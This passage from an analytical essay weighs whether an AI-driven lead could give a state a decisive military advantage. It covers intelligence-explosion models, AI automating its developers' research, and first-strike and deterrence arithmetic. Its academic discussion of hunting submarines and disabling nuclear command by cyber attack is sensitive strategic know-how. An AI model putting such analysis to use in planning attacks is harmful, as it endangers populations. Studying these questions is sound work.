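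Better algorithms may also need more computing power to be of much use. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme model in which capability equals min(*A*, *T*) × *T*, where *A* is the quality of the algorithms and *T* is the computing power used in training. If a developer keeps *T* fixed, capability rises with *A* only until *A* equals *T*, and then stays at *T*² however good the algorithms become.

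Some parts of AI R&D may be much easier to automate than others. If training a model requires two processes that cost the same, and AI makes one of them a thousand times cheaper, the total cost falls only by about half. Cunningham and colleagues expect such imbalances to produce growth spurts, in which progress speeds up until the unimproved part limits it. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares the AI system to a robot that helps to pick apples, and cites commentators who think AI has so far taken only the low-hanging fruit.

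Training time may limit how quickly AI can improve. Some training runs last three months or more. If every improvement required a new three-month run, capability could double weekly only if each model were about 8,000 times as capable as the one before. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, shows that growth cannot become infinite in a finite time unless the time each round of improvement takes falls rapidly towards zero. Developers can avoid some of the delay by improving an existing model repeatedly, or by finding ways to train with less computation, but it is unclear how much this would help.

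Cunningham and colleagues use the term "intelligence explosion" only for growth that would become infinite. Chan and colleagues use it when years of progress happen in months or less. Ord's point counts against infinite growth, but a rival could still lose a great deal during a burst of growth that later slows down.

### Evidence from 2026

Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, reports that AI systems completed 26 per cent of its research and development work in August 2026 with only high-level human supervision, up from 1 per cent in March. AI systems wrote more than 80 per cent of its approved code in May, up from a few per cent in January 2025. Its staff had earlier used chatbots mainly to write short pieces of code, which they copied into their own files, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*.

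These are the company's own figures, and they measure the share of work done by AI systems rather than the gain in speed. If AI systems did 26 per cent of a project instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, the project would finish about 1.35 times as fast. The true effect could be smaller if people must check the work, or larger if AI systems also do research nobody would otherwise have attempted.

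Cunningham and colleagues try to connect such reports to their condition. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests of AI systems. They estimate that acceleration becomes self-sustaining if a one-point gain on the index makes AI research at least 15 per cent more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when AI gave engineers little or no clear benefit. Anthropic's researchers more recently estimated that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent per point, compounded. Reaching the 15 per cent threshold would have required a more than ninefold gain over the same period.

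The fourfold figure is probably too high, since it rests on the researchers' own impressions and research needs more than people. That makes a self-sustaining acceleration over this period look less likely. But an average over 16 points can hide a rise in the last few, and Cunningham and colleagues think the benefit per point is increasing. Two of them called the calibration "very loose" in a note published by METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI systems, and said they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

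METR has also tested AI systems on a real research task. Volunteers had found 82 ways to speed up the training of a small language model, which together made it 33 times faster. METR gave six AI models a highly optimised version of the training program and a budget of up to $10,000, and The Decoder reports that they made only small further contributions. This was a hard starting point because people had already made the easy improvements, but an intelligence explosion would also have to continue after those were gone.

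Chan and colleagues, several of whom work for AI companies, agree that productivity gains have not yet reached the threshold, but think that newer systems are probably approaching it. They also think full automation could have larger effects. Those effects depend crucially on the return to research effort, which is roughly the number of times software efficiency doubles when research effort doubles once. If the return is above 1, an automated workforce would grow fast enough to overcome diminishing returns. They rely on estimates by Ho and Whitfill, which lie between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research. If the return stayed at that level and no other bottleneck appeared, progress would be ten times as fast within about a year and a half.

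Cunningham and colleagues put what seems to be the same quantity at about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have each roughly tripled every year. At exactly 1, full automation would leave progress steady instead of speeding it up. So a modest disagreement about past data leads to forecasts of either a tenfold acceleration or none. Developers could narrow the disagreement by publishing how they divide research spending among staff, experiments and running AI systems.

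Forecasts do not resolve this question either. In *Automating AI Research*, Clark (2026) puts the chance at 60 per cent or more that an AI system able to build its own successor without human involvement will exist by the end of 2028. Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic and one of Chan's co-authors. In August 2025, experts surveyed for METR gave a median chance of 20 per cent that the growth of effective computing power would triple by 2029, and skilled forecasters gave 8 per cent. Clark's forecast and the METR survey concern different events, since an AI system might build its successor no faster than people could. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) cites a newer forecast, from November 2026, in which the AI Futures Project expects the intelligence explosion in 2027 "after all".

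### What a lead of a few months is worth

As with Gubrud's replicators, if capability doubles every *T* months, a side with a lead of *L* months is 2^(*L*/*T*) times as capable as its rival. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that algorithmic efficiency grows between threefold and tenfold a year, which means that it doubles every three and a half to seven and a half months. A four-month doubling time is therefore near the fast end of recent experience.

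| Doubling time | One-week lead | Three-month lead | One-year lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1.01 to 1 | 1.2 to 1 | 2 to 1 |
| 4 months | 1.04 to 1 | 1.7 to 1 | 8 to 1 |
| 1 month | 1.2 to 1 | 8 to 1 | 4,000 to 1 |
| 1 week | 2 to 1 | 8,000 to 1 | growth probably meets a limit first |

At today's pace, a three-month lead is a modest advantage. Progress would have to be about 17 times as fast for that lead to be worth 8,000 to 1. The tenfold acceleration that Chan and colleagues consider would reduce a four-month doubling time to about 12 days and make a three-month lead worth about 180 to 1. Drexler's single day is much harder to justify, because progress would have to be about 120 times as fast as it is now for a one-day lag to mean even a factor of two.

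A three-month lead may give a state a large advantage for longer than three months. Suppose two states develop the same technology at the same pace, but one starts three months later. Each state's capability doubles every four months until it reaches a threshold, then every week for thirteen weeks, and then stops growing. The leader is 1.7 times as capable as its rival when it crosses the threshold. Within three weeks it is more than ten times as capable, and its advantage peaks at about 8,000 to 1, just as the rival reaches the threshold. The rival catches up thirteen weeks later. In total, the leader is more than ten times as capable as its rival for about twenty weeks.

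None of these ratios measures military strength, and even "twice as capable" has no fixed meaning. Cunningham and colleagues treat each extra point on the capabilities index as a 2.7-fold rise in capability. A different scale would have left the condition for acceleration unchanged but made the gap between two AI systems look much larger or smaller.

The ratios might describe the number of automated researchers a little better. But 8,000 times as many researchers would not produce 8,000 times as many useful weapon designs, because they would duplicate one another's work and wait for the same tests. Cunningham and colleagues also distinguish narrow capabilities, which help improve algorithms, from broad ones that matter to the rest of the economy. An AI system could become superb at tasks that a computer can check, such as coding, and remain mediocre at planning a campaign against an enemy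 who hides and lies. Chan and colleagues expect slower progress wherever AI must learn from physical experiments. Developing many weapons would probably require such experiments.

### Theft, imitation and whether a lead grows

Some strategists expect a small lead in AI to become permanent, a view that *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) calls the dominance doctrine. They think that once AI does the research, the gap between the leader and everyone else can only grow, so the first state to reach that stage will stay ahead and later convert its lead into military superiority.

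This doesn't follow from the feedback loop alone. In the example of the two states, the ratio between them grew enormously, but the lag stayed at three months and the rival caught up once growth stopped. For the lag to grow, the leader needs another advantage. It might use the extra income from its better AI to buy more chips, or use the AI to hinder its rivals. Cunningham and colleagues note that AI companies already use revenue from better models to buy computing power. But data centres take years to build, so that loop may be too slow to matter within three months.

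Rivals can also shorten the lag by copying published methods, hiring away researchers or stealing a finished AI model. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) presents a model in which sharing improvements between organisations can make AI research across the field self-amplifying, even if no single organisation's research is. If the real world works this way, a state that cut itself off to protect its secrets might slow its own progress.

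Theft works best when progress is slow. If capability doubles every four months, the leader's current model is 1.2 times as capable as one stolen a month ago, but if it doubles every week, the leader's is about 20 times as capable. A spy who could send home every new version would keep the gap small, though a leader that understood the stakes would presumably try hard to prevent this.

Someone who stole a perfect copy of the leader's AI system would still need computers to run it. A thief with a tenth of the leader's chips could run only about a tenth as many automated researchers, but one with more chips than the leader might pull ahead. How many chips each side has could then matter more than which side made the discovery.

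### From better AI to weapons in the field

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) distinguishes an intelligence explosion from a technology explosion and an industrial explosion. A military lead could require all three, since after AI improves, somebody must still invent the weapons and build them in quantity. Chan and colleagues accept that even superhuman AI might not greatly speed up technological development, because experiments, supply chains for special materials and regulation all take time.

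A head start in ordinary factory production, unlike one in software, gives a smaller relative advantage as both sides keep building. Suppose two states each build a factory that makes 100 drones a month, and one starts three months before the other. Eighteen months after the first factory starts, the leader has 1,800 drones and its rival has 1,500, a ratio of only 1.2 to 1. To keep a large advantage, the leader needs much better designs, far more factories, or, as Gubrud supposed, factories that can build other factories.

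Politics may slow construction further. Cunningham and colleagues cite a report by *The Economist* that local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026. A government that believed its survival was at stake could probably override such opposition, but it would find it harder to shorten the time it takes to pour concrete and build power lines and chip factories.

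A production delay does not eliminate a lead. If both sides need eighteen months to turn a new design into a weapon, the state that began three months earlier still gets its first weapons three months earlier. But the delay gives the rival time to respond, perhaps by dispersing its forces, building cheap countermeasures or stealing the design. That time is a real protection as long as the rival knows what to prepare for.

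Some military uses need no new factory. A state could send better software to the drones, sensors and satellites it already owns, and a cyberattack needs little besides computers and access to the target. Chan and colleagues cite cyberspace as a field in which a modest military lead could become decisive. They also note that defenders in largely digital fields could use AI to find and repair weaknesses as fast as attackers discover them. But that works only if the defenders' AI is nearly as good as the attackers', and a state that had fallen behind would not have such AI.

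## Whether a technological lead could defeat nuclear retaliation

A state that falls behind in AI still has its nuclear weapons. Drexler did not explain how the leading state would protect itself from them, and most of Gubrud's ways of neutralising them relied on machines that nobody has built. Testing the premise that a lead would be decisive means asking what a government would have to find, destroy, block or disable before it could attack a nuclear-armed rival without losing its own cities.

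### What a lead must achieve to be decisive

A lead of this kind is usually called a decisive strategic advantage, a term that Pimpale, in *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, traces to the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, quote Bostrom's 2014 definition, which requires technological and other advantages great enough for "complete world domination". *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) also requires that the leader be able to get its way across all levers of power and keep that position indefinitely. A state that disarmed its rivals for a month might meet Bostrom's definition but fail the stricter one if those rivals rebuilt their forces.

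A lead can be enormous and still meet neither definition. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) points out that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage only if it stopped nuclear powers from credibly threatening to retaliate. The political scientist James Fearon doubts that it would, in his essay "One Does Not Simply Dismiss the Nuclear Revolution" in Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025). His example is North Korea, which has a minuscule economy and 7 per cent as many people as the United States. Before nuclear weapons, such a country would have been almost helpless against a determined great power unless it had a strong ally. North Korea's nuclear weapons now make it quite secure against invasion, and having thousands more warheads has given the United States no noticeable power to make it disarm.

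Fearon argues that to defeat nuclear retaliation, the leader in AI would need either a first strike that disarmed its rival or a nearly perfect defence against the rival's weapons.

### Finding submarines

An attacker would have to locate every missile submarine at sea and destroy them all at nearly the same time, before any could fire. AI might help with the search. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (Horowitz 2026), written for a roundtable in the *Texas National Security Review*, describes sensors that could be placed in advance at chokepoints, such as the waters between Greenland, Iceland and the United Kingdom, to report passing submarines. Task Force Ocean, a US Navy research effort, sought to gather ocean data and train algorithms to track submarines better than people do.

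Detecting a submarine at a chokepoint is not enough to destroy it a week later. At 10 kilometres an hour, slow enough to stay quiet, it could by then be anywhere within 1,680 kilometres of the chokepoint. The attacker needs either to track it continuously or to have sensors across most of the ocean.

Suppose a state has 12 missile submarines, all at sea, and an attacker has a 95 per cent chance of destroying each one, independently of the others. The chance of destroying all 12 is 0.95 to the power of 12, or 54 per cent. At 99 per cent per submarine, it rises to 89 per cent. Otherwise at least one submarine survives, and if it carries 16 missiles with four warheads each, it can fire 64 warheads.

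Independence is a strong assumption, because all 12 submarines might have the same noisy pump design or follow patrol patterns that the same AI system has learned to predict. The last column of the table adds a 10 per cent chance that the attacker has found a flaw that exposes the whole fleet.

| Chance of destroying each submarine | All 12 destroyed, if independent | All 12 destroyed, with a possible common flaw |
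|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.02% | 10% |
| 90% | 28% | 35% |
| 95% | 54% | 59% |
| 99% | 89% | 90% |

The common flaw matters most in the top row, where the fleet otherwise looks almost completely safe. Building more submarines of the same type would not bring the risk below 10 per cent. Adding a different kind of force that doesn't share the flaw, such as land-based missiles, would help more. The attacker's systems can have common flaws too. If its sensor network has a one-in-five chance of failing altogether during the attack, a 99 per cent chance of destroying each submarine gives only a 71 per cent chance of destroying all 12.

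Fearon expects a worried state to spread its weapons more widely, perhaps by hiding some on the seabed or in remote orbits. He also relays Andrew Lim's suggestion that the United States, Russia and China could station missile submarines in Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai, where enemy submarine hunters could not follow. But a lake is much smaller than an ocean, so this would give less protection against a search from space.

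### Tracking mobile launchers

Some states also move missiles around on large trucks. Horowitz thinks drones could watch these launchers for long periods while algorithms combined data from many sources quickly enough to track them almost in real time.

Speed matters because a launcher keeps moving after the attacker last sees it. Suppose it travels at 50 kilometres an hour in any direction, and a warhead destroys any launcher within 3 kilometres. If the warhead arrives 30 minutes after the last sighting, the launcher could be anywhere within a 25-kilometre radius. Covering that area would take about 70 warheads, even if their blast areas fitted together without gaps or overlaps. With a five-minute delay, it would take about two. AI that shortened the time between seeing and hitting a target could therefore greatly reduce the number of warheads needed, without any improvement in the warheads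 themselves. Limited road networks would make the attacker's task easier still.

The defender can make each sighting less reliable. If it builds nine convincing decoys for every launcher, an attacker that can't tell them apart has ten times as many targets to hit. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* summarises Edward Geist's view that AI will help with this kind of deception and act as a "fog of war machine".

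Fearon reports that Geist also makes a stronger claim about sensor fusion, the combining of readings from many sensors into one reliable picture. Geist argues from theoretical computer science that no computer could solve the fusion problems that a fully successful first strike would pose. This argument may be too strong, because a problem can be intractable in general while a good approximation works against one country's launchers on the roads it uses. His case for decoys seems safer, since it requires only that deception stay cheaper than detection.

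### Intercepting the weapons that survive

A missile shield would have to be extraordinarily good to protect a country by itself. Against 100 incoming warheads, a shield with an independent 95 per cent chance of stopping each one would let about five through. The chance that it would stop them all is 0.6 per cent. If the chance of stopping each warhead rose to 99 per cent, the chance of stopping them all would still be only 37 per cent.

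Opponents can also change how they attack. Fearon mentions hypersonic missiles that alter course unpredictably, weapons that travel part of the way round the Earth in orbit, and large numbers of decoys. A state could programme its missiles on isolated computers so that they need no signals after launch. It could also smuggle small nuclear devices into the rival's country instead of using missiles, as smugglers already do with large quantities of drugs. He points out that Ukraine smuggled drones deep into Russia to attack airfields.

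These countermeasures are a good reason to doubt that any shield would be perfect. But Fearon assesses the first strike and the shield separately, and a leader could use both. In the earlier silo example, an attack left 40 of 1,000 missiles. If each carried one warhead and a shield stopped 95 per cent of them, about two would arrive, which is still enough to destroy the centres of two cities. If better targeting left only five missiles, the same shield would have a 77 per cent chance of stopping them all. A first strike and a shield together can thus come much closer to success than either could alone.

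Smuggled bombs would evade both parts of the combination. But a state would have to plant them in advance, and their discovery could start the war they were meant to prevent.

### Cyber attack and untried weapons

Amadori and colleagues report that believers in AI dominance think advanced cyberwarfare might completely disable a rival's ability to retaliate. If the attacker could stop submarine crews from receiving an order to fire, it would not have to destroy any submarines at first. To do so, it would have to break into every channel that could carry the order, remain unnoticed, and make them all fail when it chose.

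Fearon also thinks that engineers would eventually restore a disabled command system, so the attacker would have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government before then. Malicious software that damaged the weapons themselves might give the attacker more time. Fearon recommends isolating nuclear systems more strictly from outside networks and combining strong encryption with printed tables of random codes. He would be surprised if no such method could make the communication links impenetrable, but this is a guess about the limits of an attacker that might be much better than any human at finding weaknesses.

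A state can also arrange to retaliate without an order from the capital. According to Horowitz, most accounts describe the Soviet Perimeter system as designed to try to contact the General Staff after detecting a nuclear attack and, if nobody answered, to pass launch authority to local commanders. Experts disagree about how the system worked and whether the Soviet Union ever fully deployed it. Cutting off the leaders of a state with such a system might not prevent retaliation, but the system could also make a malfunction far more dangerous.

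Some proposed weapons go well beyond existing technology. The AI commentator Leopold Aschenbrenner claims that superintelligent AI could locate an enemy's nuclear weapons with sensors and disable them with billions of tiny drones. A commentary by the Institute for Law & AI accepts that he could be right but suggests that nuclear arsenals might prove quite resistant.

For any such route, Pimpale proposes asking what materials it needs, how long an actor would have to control the AI, and what could counter it. Billions of drones need factories, power supplies and a way to reach guarded bases across a hostile country, and the rival might notice any of these. Drones therefore seem unlikely to provide a breakthrough that wins in days, unless something like Gubrud's replicators builds them.

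Fearon compares some of this speculation to Calvinball, a comic-strip game in which the players make up the rules as they go along. He has no countermeasure for an AI that can break into isolated computers by brainwashing the officers who run them. He notes that an AI able to control minds would create problems far larger than the loss of a nuclear deterrent. That is fair, but it means his confidence covers only capabilities short of mind control.

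### Whether defenders could adapt in time

In 2017 the political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argued, in *The New Era of Counterforce*, that nuclear arsenals were already becoming easier to destroy. More accurate weapons make hardened silos less protective, and better remote sensing makes weapons harder to hide. On this view, AI would speed up an existing trend. Critics reply that the side hiding its weapons has usually adapted faster than the side hunting for them expected.

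Pimpale (2026) argues in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* that a sufficiently large AI lead could make a disarming strike possible. In *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, he describes AI-accelerated military research and development as the likely route. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* gives a hypothetical example of the same problem from the mid-1950s. If the United States had acquired a fully working intercontinental missile then, while the Soviet Union still relied on bombers and had no nuclear submarines, it would have been strongly tempted to strike before Soviet forces became more varied. In reality, progress was slow enough for rivals to protect themselves, but automated military research might not leave them time to do so.

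A missile submarine may serve for about 40 years. If AI sped up research on undersea sensing tenfold, a decade would bring as much progress as the submarine's designers had expected in a century. They cannot build in protection against sensors nobody has thought of yet, and replacing the fleet would take many years.

Fearon is more confident that defenders can respond. He expects that if a state tries to escape retaliation, its rivals will pursue determined countermeasures, many of which they could develop without advanced AI. Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace also think AI will probably not end nuclear deterrence. In their November 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, they treated this question as crucial to how much is at stake in the AI competition. If deterrence survives, the country leading in AI will still be significantly limited in what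 it can impose on nuclear-armed opponents.

Much of this disagreement depends on whether a rival could adopt countermeasures before the leader could use its advantage. Decoys, printed codes and stricter isolation of computers might take months, and new submarines would take much longer. Fearon acknowledges that the speed of the response depends on politics and organisation. His argument is less reassuring if the leader needs only better software for the satellites and sensors it already owns, because a rival might then lose part of its protection before it knew it had to respond.

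### The odds a leader would need

Having a good chance of success is different from having a good reason to attack. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a formula that connects the two. Let *s* be the probability that a first strike succeeds, *D* the damage from retaliation if it fails, *I* the cost of making the strike, and *V* the gain from success. The attacker breaks even when

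*sV* − (1 − *s*)*D* − *I* = 0,

so the gain must be at least

*V* = (*I* + (1 − *s*)*D*) / *s*.

Suppose that *D* is 100 and *I* is 1, in whatever units the government uses to weigh its losses. The gain would have to be worth about 87 if the chance of destroying all 12 submarines were 54 per cent, but only about 14 if the chance were 89 per cent. The formula treats a strike as either a complete success or a complete failure, and assigns peace a value of zero. A government content with the existing situation would require a larger gain.

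The attacker must also trust its estimate of *s*. A disarming strike would depend on thousands of uncertain steps, and nobody could test them together in advance. For this reason, Fearon does not see how even a very advanced AI could reliably estimate the chance of success. Greater intelligence can improve the plan, but it doesn't by itself provide that test. If the AI's simulations put the chance of success at 99 per cent, a gain of only about 2 would justify attacking. But if there is one chance in ten that the simulations have left out something fatal to the plan, the real probability falls to 89 per cent and the necessary gain rises to about 13.

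Doubt about the estimate helps deterrence only if the leading state takes it seriously. A reckless government, or one that valued permanent dominance extremely highly, might attack at odds that most governments would reject.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* contrasts this nuclear case with a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual work. It argues that the loser of an AGI race has no credible second strike because the winner dominates in every domain. This assumes, without showing, that the winner's lead is decisive. If the loser's submarines can still fire, the loser still has a second strike, and the winner must still include *D* in its calculation.

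### When the fear of vulnerability is enough

A state can believe that it is about to lose its second-strike force even when that force is effective. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, note that even unjustified worries about a first strike might make states "quick on the trigger" in a crisis. Conversely, a cyber attack might disable a government's weapons without its knowledge. The government would then feel no pressure to fire early, but in a confrontation it might take risks it would otherwise have avoided.

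Horowitz explains how people can misjudge a technology's capabilities as it develops. They overestimate how well it works during an early "hype period" and may later underestimate it, creating a "trust gap". Exaggerated claims about AI that can find submarines could therefore frighten a rival years before any system can do so. They might also persuade the country with the technological lead that it could win a war it would in fact lose.

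To use its weapons before they are destroyed, a frightened government can launch as soon as its sensors report an attack, give local commanders permission in advance to fire, or automate parts of the decision. These measures make retaliation more certain, but they can also make an accidental launch more likely. Horowitz expects states that are very confident in their second-strike forces to be less likely to use AI in such dangerous ways.

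Launching on warning brings back the problem of false alarms that Gromyko raised in 1958. In 1983 a Soviet early-warning system gave a false alarm of an American missile attack. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged the alarm false and reported a malfunction. Suppose a country has one serious false alarm a year, and its officers fail to recognise one in a hundred. Over ten years, the chance of at least one such failure is about 10 per cent. If shorter deadlines raise the failure rate to one in twenty, the chance is about 40 per cent. These rates are invented, but the risk would increase even if the threat that led to the shorter deadlines did not exist.

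The mistakes may also become more frequent for psychological reasons. According to the Texas National Security Review's (2025) outline of her argument, Rose McDermott warns that common biases in judgement can undermine deterrence, especially under time pressure. The summary of an interview with Winter-Levy and Lalwani reports that they expect AI to make nuclear rivalry more dangerous even if deterrence survives, because it could encourage arms races and riskier postures and leave leaders with very little time.

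Fearon thinks a modest improvement in a state's first-strike prospects would probably not lead it to plan an attack in peacetime. He worries more about an intense crisis, in which each side fears that the other is about to strike. An AI lead may therefore have practical effects on nuclear forces long before anyone can carry out the disarming strike that would make the lead decisive.

### Dominating a rival without attacking it

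The threat of nuclear retaliation protects a state best against attacks serious enough to justify it. A state with a technological lead might gain a great deal without ever making such an attack. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, describes a leading state that interferes with its rivals' AI development while it builds an economic and industrial advantage, and only later a military one.

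The economic gap could become very wide. If the leader's economy grew by 30 per cent a year and its rival's by 3 per cent, the ratio of the leader's economy to its rival's would grow about tenfold in a decade. The leader could offer other countries better trade and technology than the rival could, and perhaps draw away its allies. The rival would never have a clear reason to risk destroying itself with a nuclear attack.

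Fearon explains where this approach should stop working. He compares war between non-nuclear powers to a wrestling match, which the stronger side tends to win. A serious dispute between nuclear powers is more like an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. The weaker side can outbid the stronger if it cares more about the outcome. A state with superb drones might therefore seize marginal territory, but it could not expect the rival's government to give up the capital on the same terms. In his view, neither better weapons nor a larger economy would let a state conquer a nuclear power or take control of its government.

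He may be right about conquest, but a weaker state could still lose its independence gradually. A threat of nuclear war is believable when an army approaches the capital, but much less so when foreign firms win another contract or a laboratory suffers an unexplained computer failure. If each step is small, the weaker state may never find one worth fighting over, even though all of them together would have been. The seriousness of this risk depends partly on how far trade and sabotage can erode a rival's independence.

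Political manipulation might extend the leader's advantage. In the same volume, Karl Mueller lists tools that could "manipulate and reprogram" an adversary's political system among the powers that enthusiasts attribute to AGI. Fearon thinks it fanciful that AI could make huge majorities believe whatever its owner wanted, and considers propaganda more likely to leave people divided and distrustful. Those divisions would weaken a rival without necessarily making it obedient, and they could make its nuclear decisions harder to predict.

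Winning a military contest would not settle what happens afterwards either. Perry World House's *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* accepts that "wonder weapons" could greatly change war, but argues that states would still face important limits in turning military strength into the political results they want. Bostrom's standard of complete world domination therefore requires more than disarming an opponent, and keeping control would be harder still.

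Covert disarmament would combine the advantages of these approaches. A leading state that could secretly disable a rival's weapons, and keep them disabled, might not reveal this until it made its first demand. Every countermeasure would depend on whether the rival regularly tested its forces and could trust the results. A government that expected such an attempt would have a reason to act while it still knew its weapons worked.

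## Why a state that fears falling behind might attack first

A government that expects to lose its deterrent can prepare for the loss or attack while its weapons still work. Drexler predicted at one point that a threatened rival might attack and at another that it would see no advantage in attacking. Theorists of war have worked out when each prediction would hold. The conditions differ for preemptive attacks, which are motivated by fear of an imminent strike, and preventive attacks, which are motivated by fear of becoming weaker later.

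### How the fear of a first strike can feed on itself

Suppose two states must each decide whether to wait or attack, without knowing what the other will do. The table uses invented numbers for how much each government values each outcome, with state A's payoff first.

| | B waits | B attacks |
|---|---|---|
| A waits | 3, 3 | −3, 2 |
| A attacks | 2, −3 | −1, −1 |

Neither state wants a war. If A is sure B will wait, A does better by waiting too, since it gets 3 instead of 2. But if A is sure B will attack, it should also attack, since it then loses 1 instead of 3. Peace can therefore last as long as both states expect it to, but an expectation of war can also sustain itself because it gives each state a reason to attack.

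Let *q* be the chance that B attacks. Waiting gives A an average payoff of 3(1 − *q*) − 3*q*, or 3 − 6*q*. Attacking gives it 2(1 − *q*) − *q*, or 2 − 3*q*. Waiting is better for A only if *q* is below one third.

Now suppose a new weapon raises the lone attacker's payoff from 2 to 2.7. A still prefers peace to a successful surprise attack, but the limit on *q* falls to about 13 per cent, so A can tolerate much less doubt about B. If the payoff rises above 3, attacking is better whatever B does, and the two states are in the position of the gunmen.

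B can make the same calculation, so A may fear an attack that B would make only out of fear of A. Schelling (1958), in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, examined whether this fear could lead two rational players to attack. He was interested in a "multiplier" that would turn a small initial chance of attack into a larger one.

In a simple version, each side starts with a 2 per cent chance of attacking by mistake and responds to fear by setting its warning systems to react sooner. If each percentage point of fear adds half a point to a state's own chance of attacking, that chance rises from 2 per cent to 3, then 3.5, and settles at 4. If it adds nine-tenths of a point instead, the chance climbs towards 20 per cent, which is below the limit of one third in the original game but above the limit of 13 per cent with the new weapon.

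Scholars dispute whether rational governments would behave like this. Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) cites the political scientist Robert Powell's argument that no such dynamic exists between rational adversaries. Fearon himself finds it far-fetched that two states would fail to settle on peace if both preferred it and could talk to each other.

The multiplier has an effect only if there is some initial doubt, since a chance of zero stays at zero however nervously the states react. A breakthrough might create that doubt, because neither side would know how the other valued a new kind of weapon. Talking may also help less than Fearon suggests. In the game above, A wants B to wait whether or not A plans to attack, so A will promise to wait in either case and B learns little from the promise. Fearon makes a similar point in the same paper about announcements that a government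 can make without sacrificing anything. Standing down some forces would be more convincing, but it would also leave the state that did it more vulnerable to attack.

### Why peaceful states can alarm each other

States that want only to be safe can still grow more afraid of each other. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation under the security dilemma*, called this problem the security dilemma. *The Security Dilemma Revisited* uses his definition, under which the dilemma exists when many of the ways a state protects itself make other states less secure.

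Jervis argued that cooperation is more likely when exploiting the other side brings little gain and being exploited does little harm. It also helps if peace is valuable and mutual conflict is costly. The game gives all of this a simple form. The highest tolerable chance of attack is

*g* / (*g* + *h*),

where *g* is what a state loses by attacking a rival that would have waited, and *h* is what it loses by waiting for a rival that attacks. In the first version, *g* is 1 and *h* is 2, which gives one third.

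Secure nuclear forces raise this limit by making every war terrible for both sides. Suppose a lone attacker now gets −9, its victim −10, and each side −9.5 if both attack. Then *g* is 12 and *h* is 0.5, so waiting is better until the chance of an enemy attack reaches 96 per cent. A breakthrough that made retaliation fail would remove most of that protection.

Jervis also thought that the dilemma eases when defence has the advantage over attack, and when other states can tell defensive preparations from offensive ones. AI makes the second condition hard to meet. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue in Perry World House's volume that AI's civilian and military uses are often functionally identical. A government that builds an AI system to find flaws in its own networks can use it to find the same flaws in a rival's, and the rival cannot easily tell which use it intends.

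The prospects for defence are better, at least in conventional war. Fearon guesses in the same volume that AI would favour defenders, because it makes weapons more accurate and attackers have to expose themselves when they cross ground. He adds that if both sides could break into each other's military networks, neither would know whether its own systems would work when needed. That uncertainty might mildly favour peace, since it makes any complicated operation riskier to begin. It would be much less reassuring if only one side could break into the other's networks.

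Fearon's 1995 paper shows how a first-strike advantage can make a compromise impossible. Suppose two states dispute something worth 1 to each, and each would lose 0.15 by fighting, whoever wins. If whichever attacks first has a 60 per cent chance of winning, a state can expect 0.45 from attacking. It will accept any share above that, so a roughly equal division satisfies both. If striking first raises the chance of winning to 70 per cent, each state wants at least 0.55, and no division can give both that much.

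But Fearon doubts that advantages of this size have started many wars by themselves. Even in July 1914, when European leaders held extreme views about the value of striking first, he finds no sign that they thought any settlement would collapse. After all, they had lived at peace with the same weapons until then. He thinks a first-strike advantage more often makes other disputes harder to settle, because it leaves fewer deals that both sides would keep. His argument from the years of peace is weaker for a sudden breakthrough, because states would not yet have lived at peace with the new weapons.

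### Why two well-informed states might still fight

War destroys things that both sides could have kept. If two governments agree about how a war would end, they should be able to divide what is at stake to match that result without fighting. Many explanations of war therefore rely on a mistake or a bluff. For example, one side may overrate its army or doubt that the other will fight.

Fearon showed that war can be rational without any such misunderstanding, because of the same commitment problem that Drexler's leading power would face. *Commitment Problems and Preventive War*, from Political Violence at a Glance, explains that both sides would prefer a guarantee of restraint to fighting, but both know the guarantee would be worthless once the rising state became dominant.

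Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, adds that explanations based on missing information give an odd account of some wars. In 1939, for instance, Britain became more willing to fight as it grew more certain about what Hitler wanted. Better information therefore does not prevent war when a state learns that it cannot accept its rival's demands.

The speed of the change in power matters as much as its size. Suppose two states share benefits worth 1 a year, and each year's benefits count for nine-tenths as much as the previous year's. Economists call this fraction the discount factor, δ. The benefits from this year onward are then worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 and so on, or 10 in total.

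The declining state expects to win 0.4 a year by fighting now, worth 4 in total. To prevent war, the rising state must offer at least 4, but it can give no more than 1 this year. The rest must come later, when the rising state will concede only what its rival could then win by fighting.

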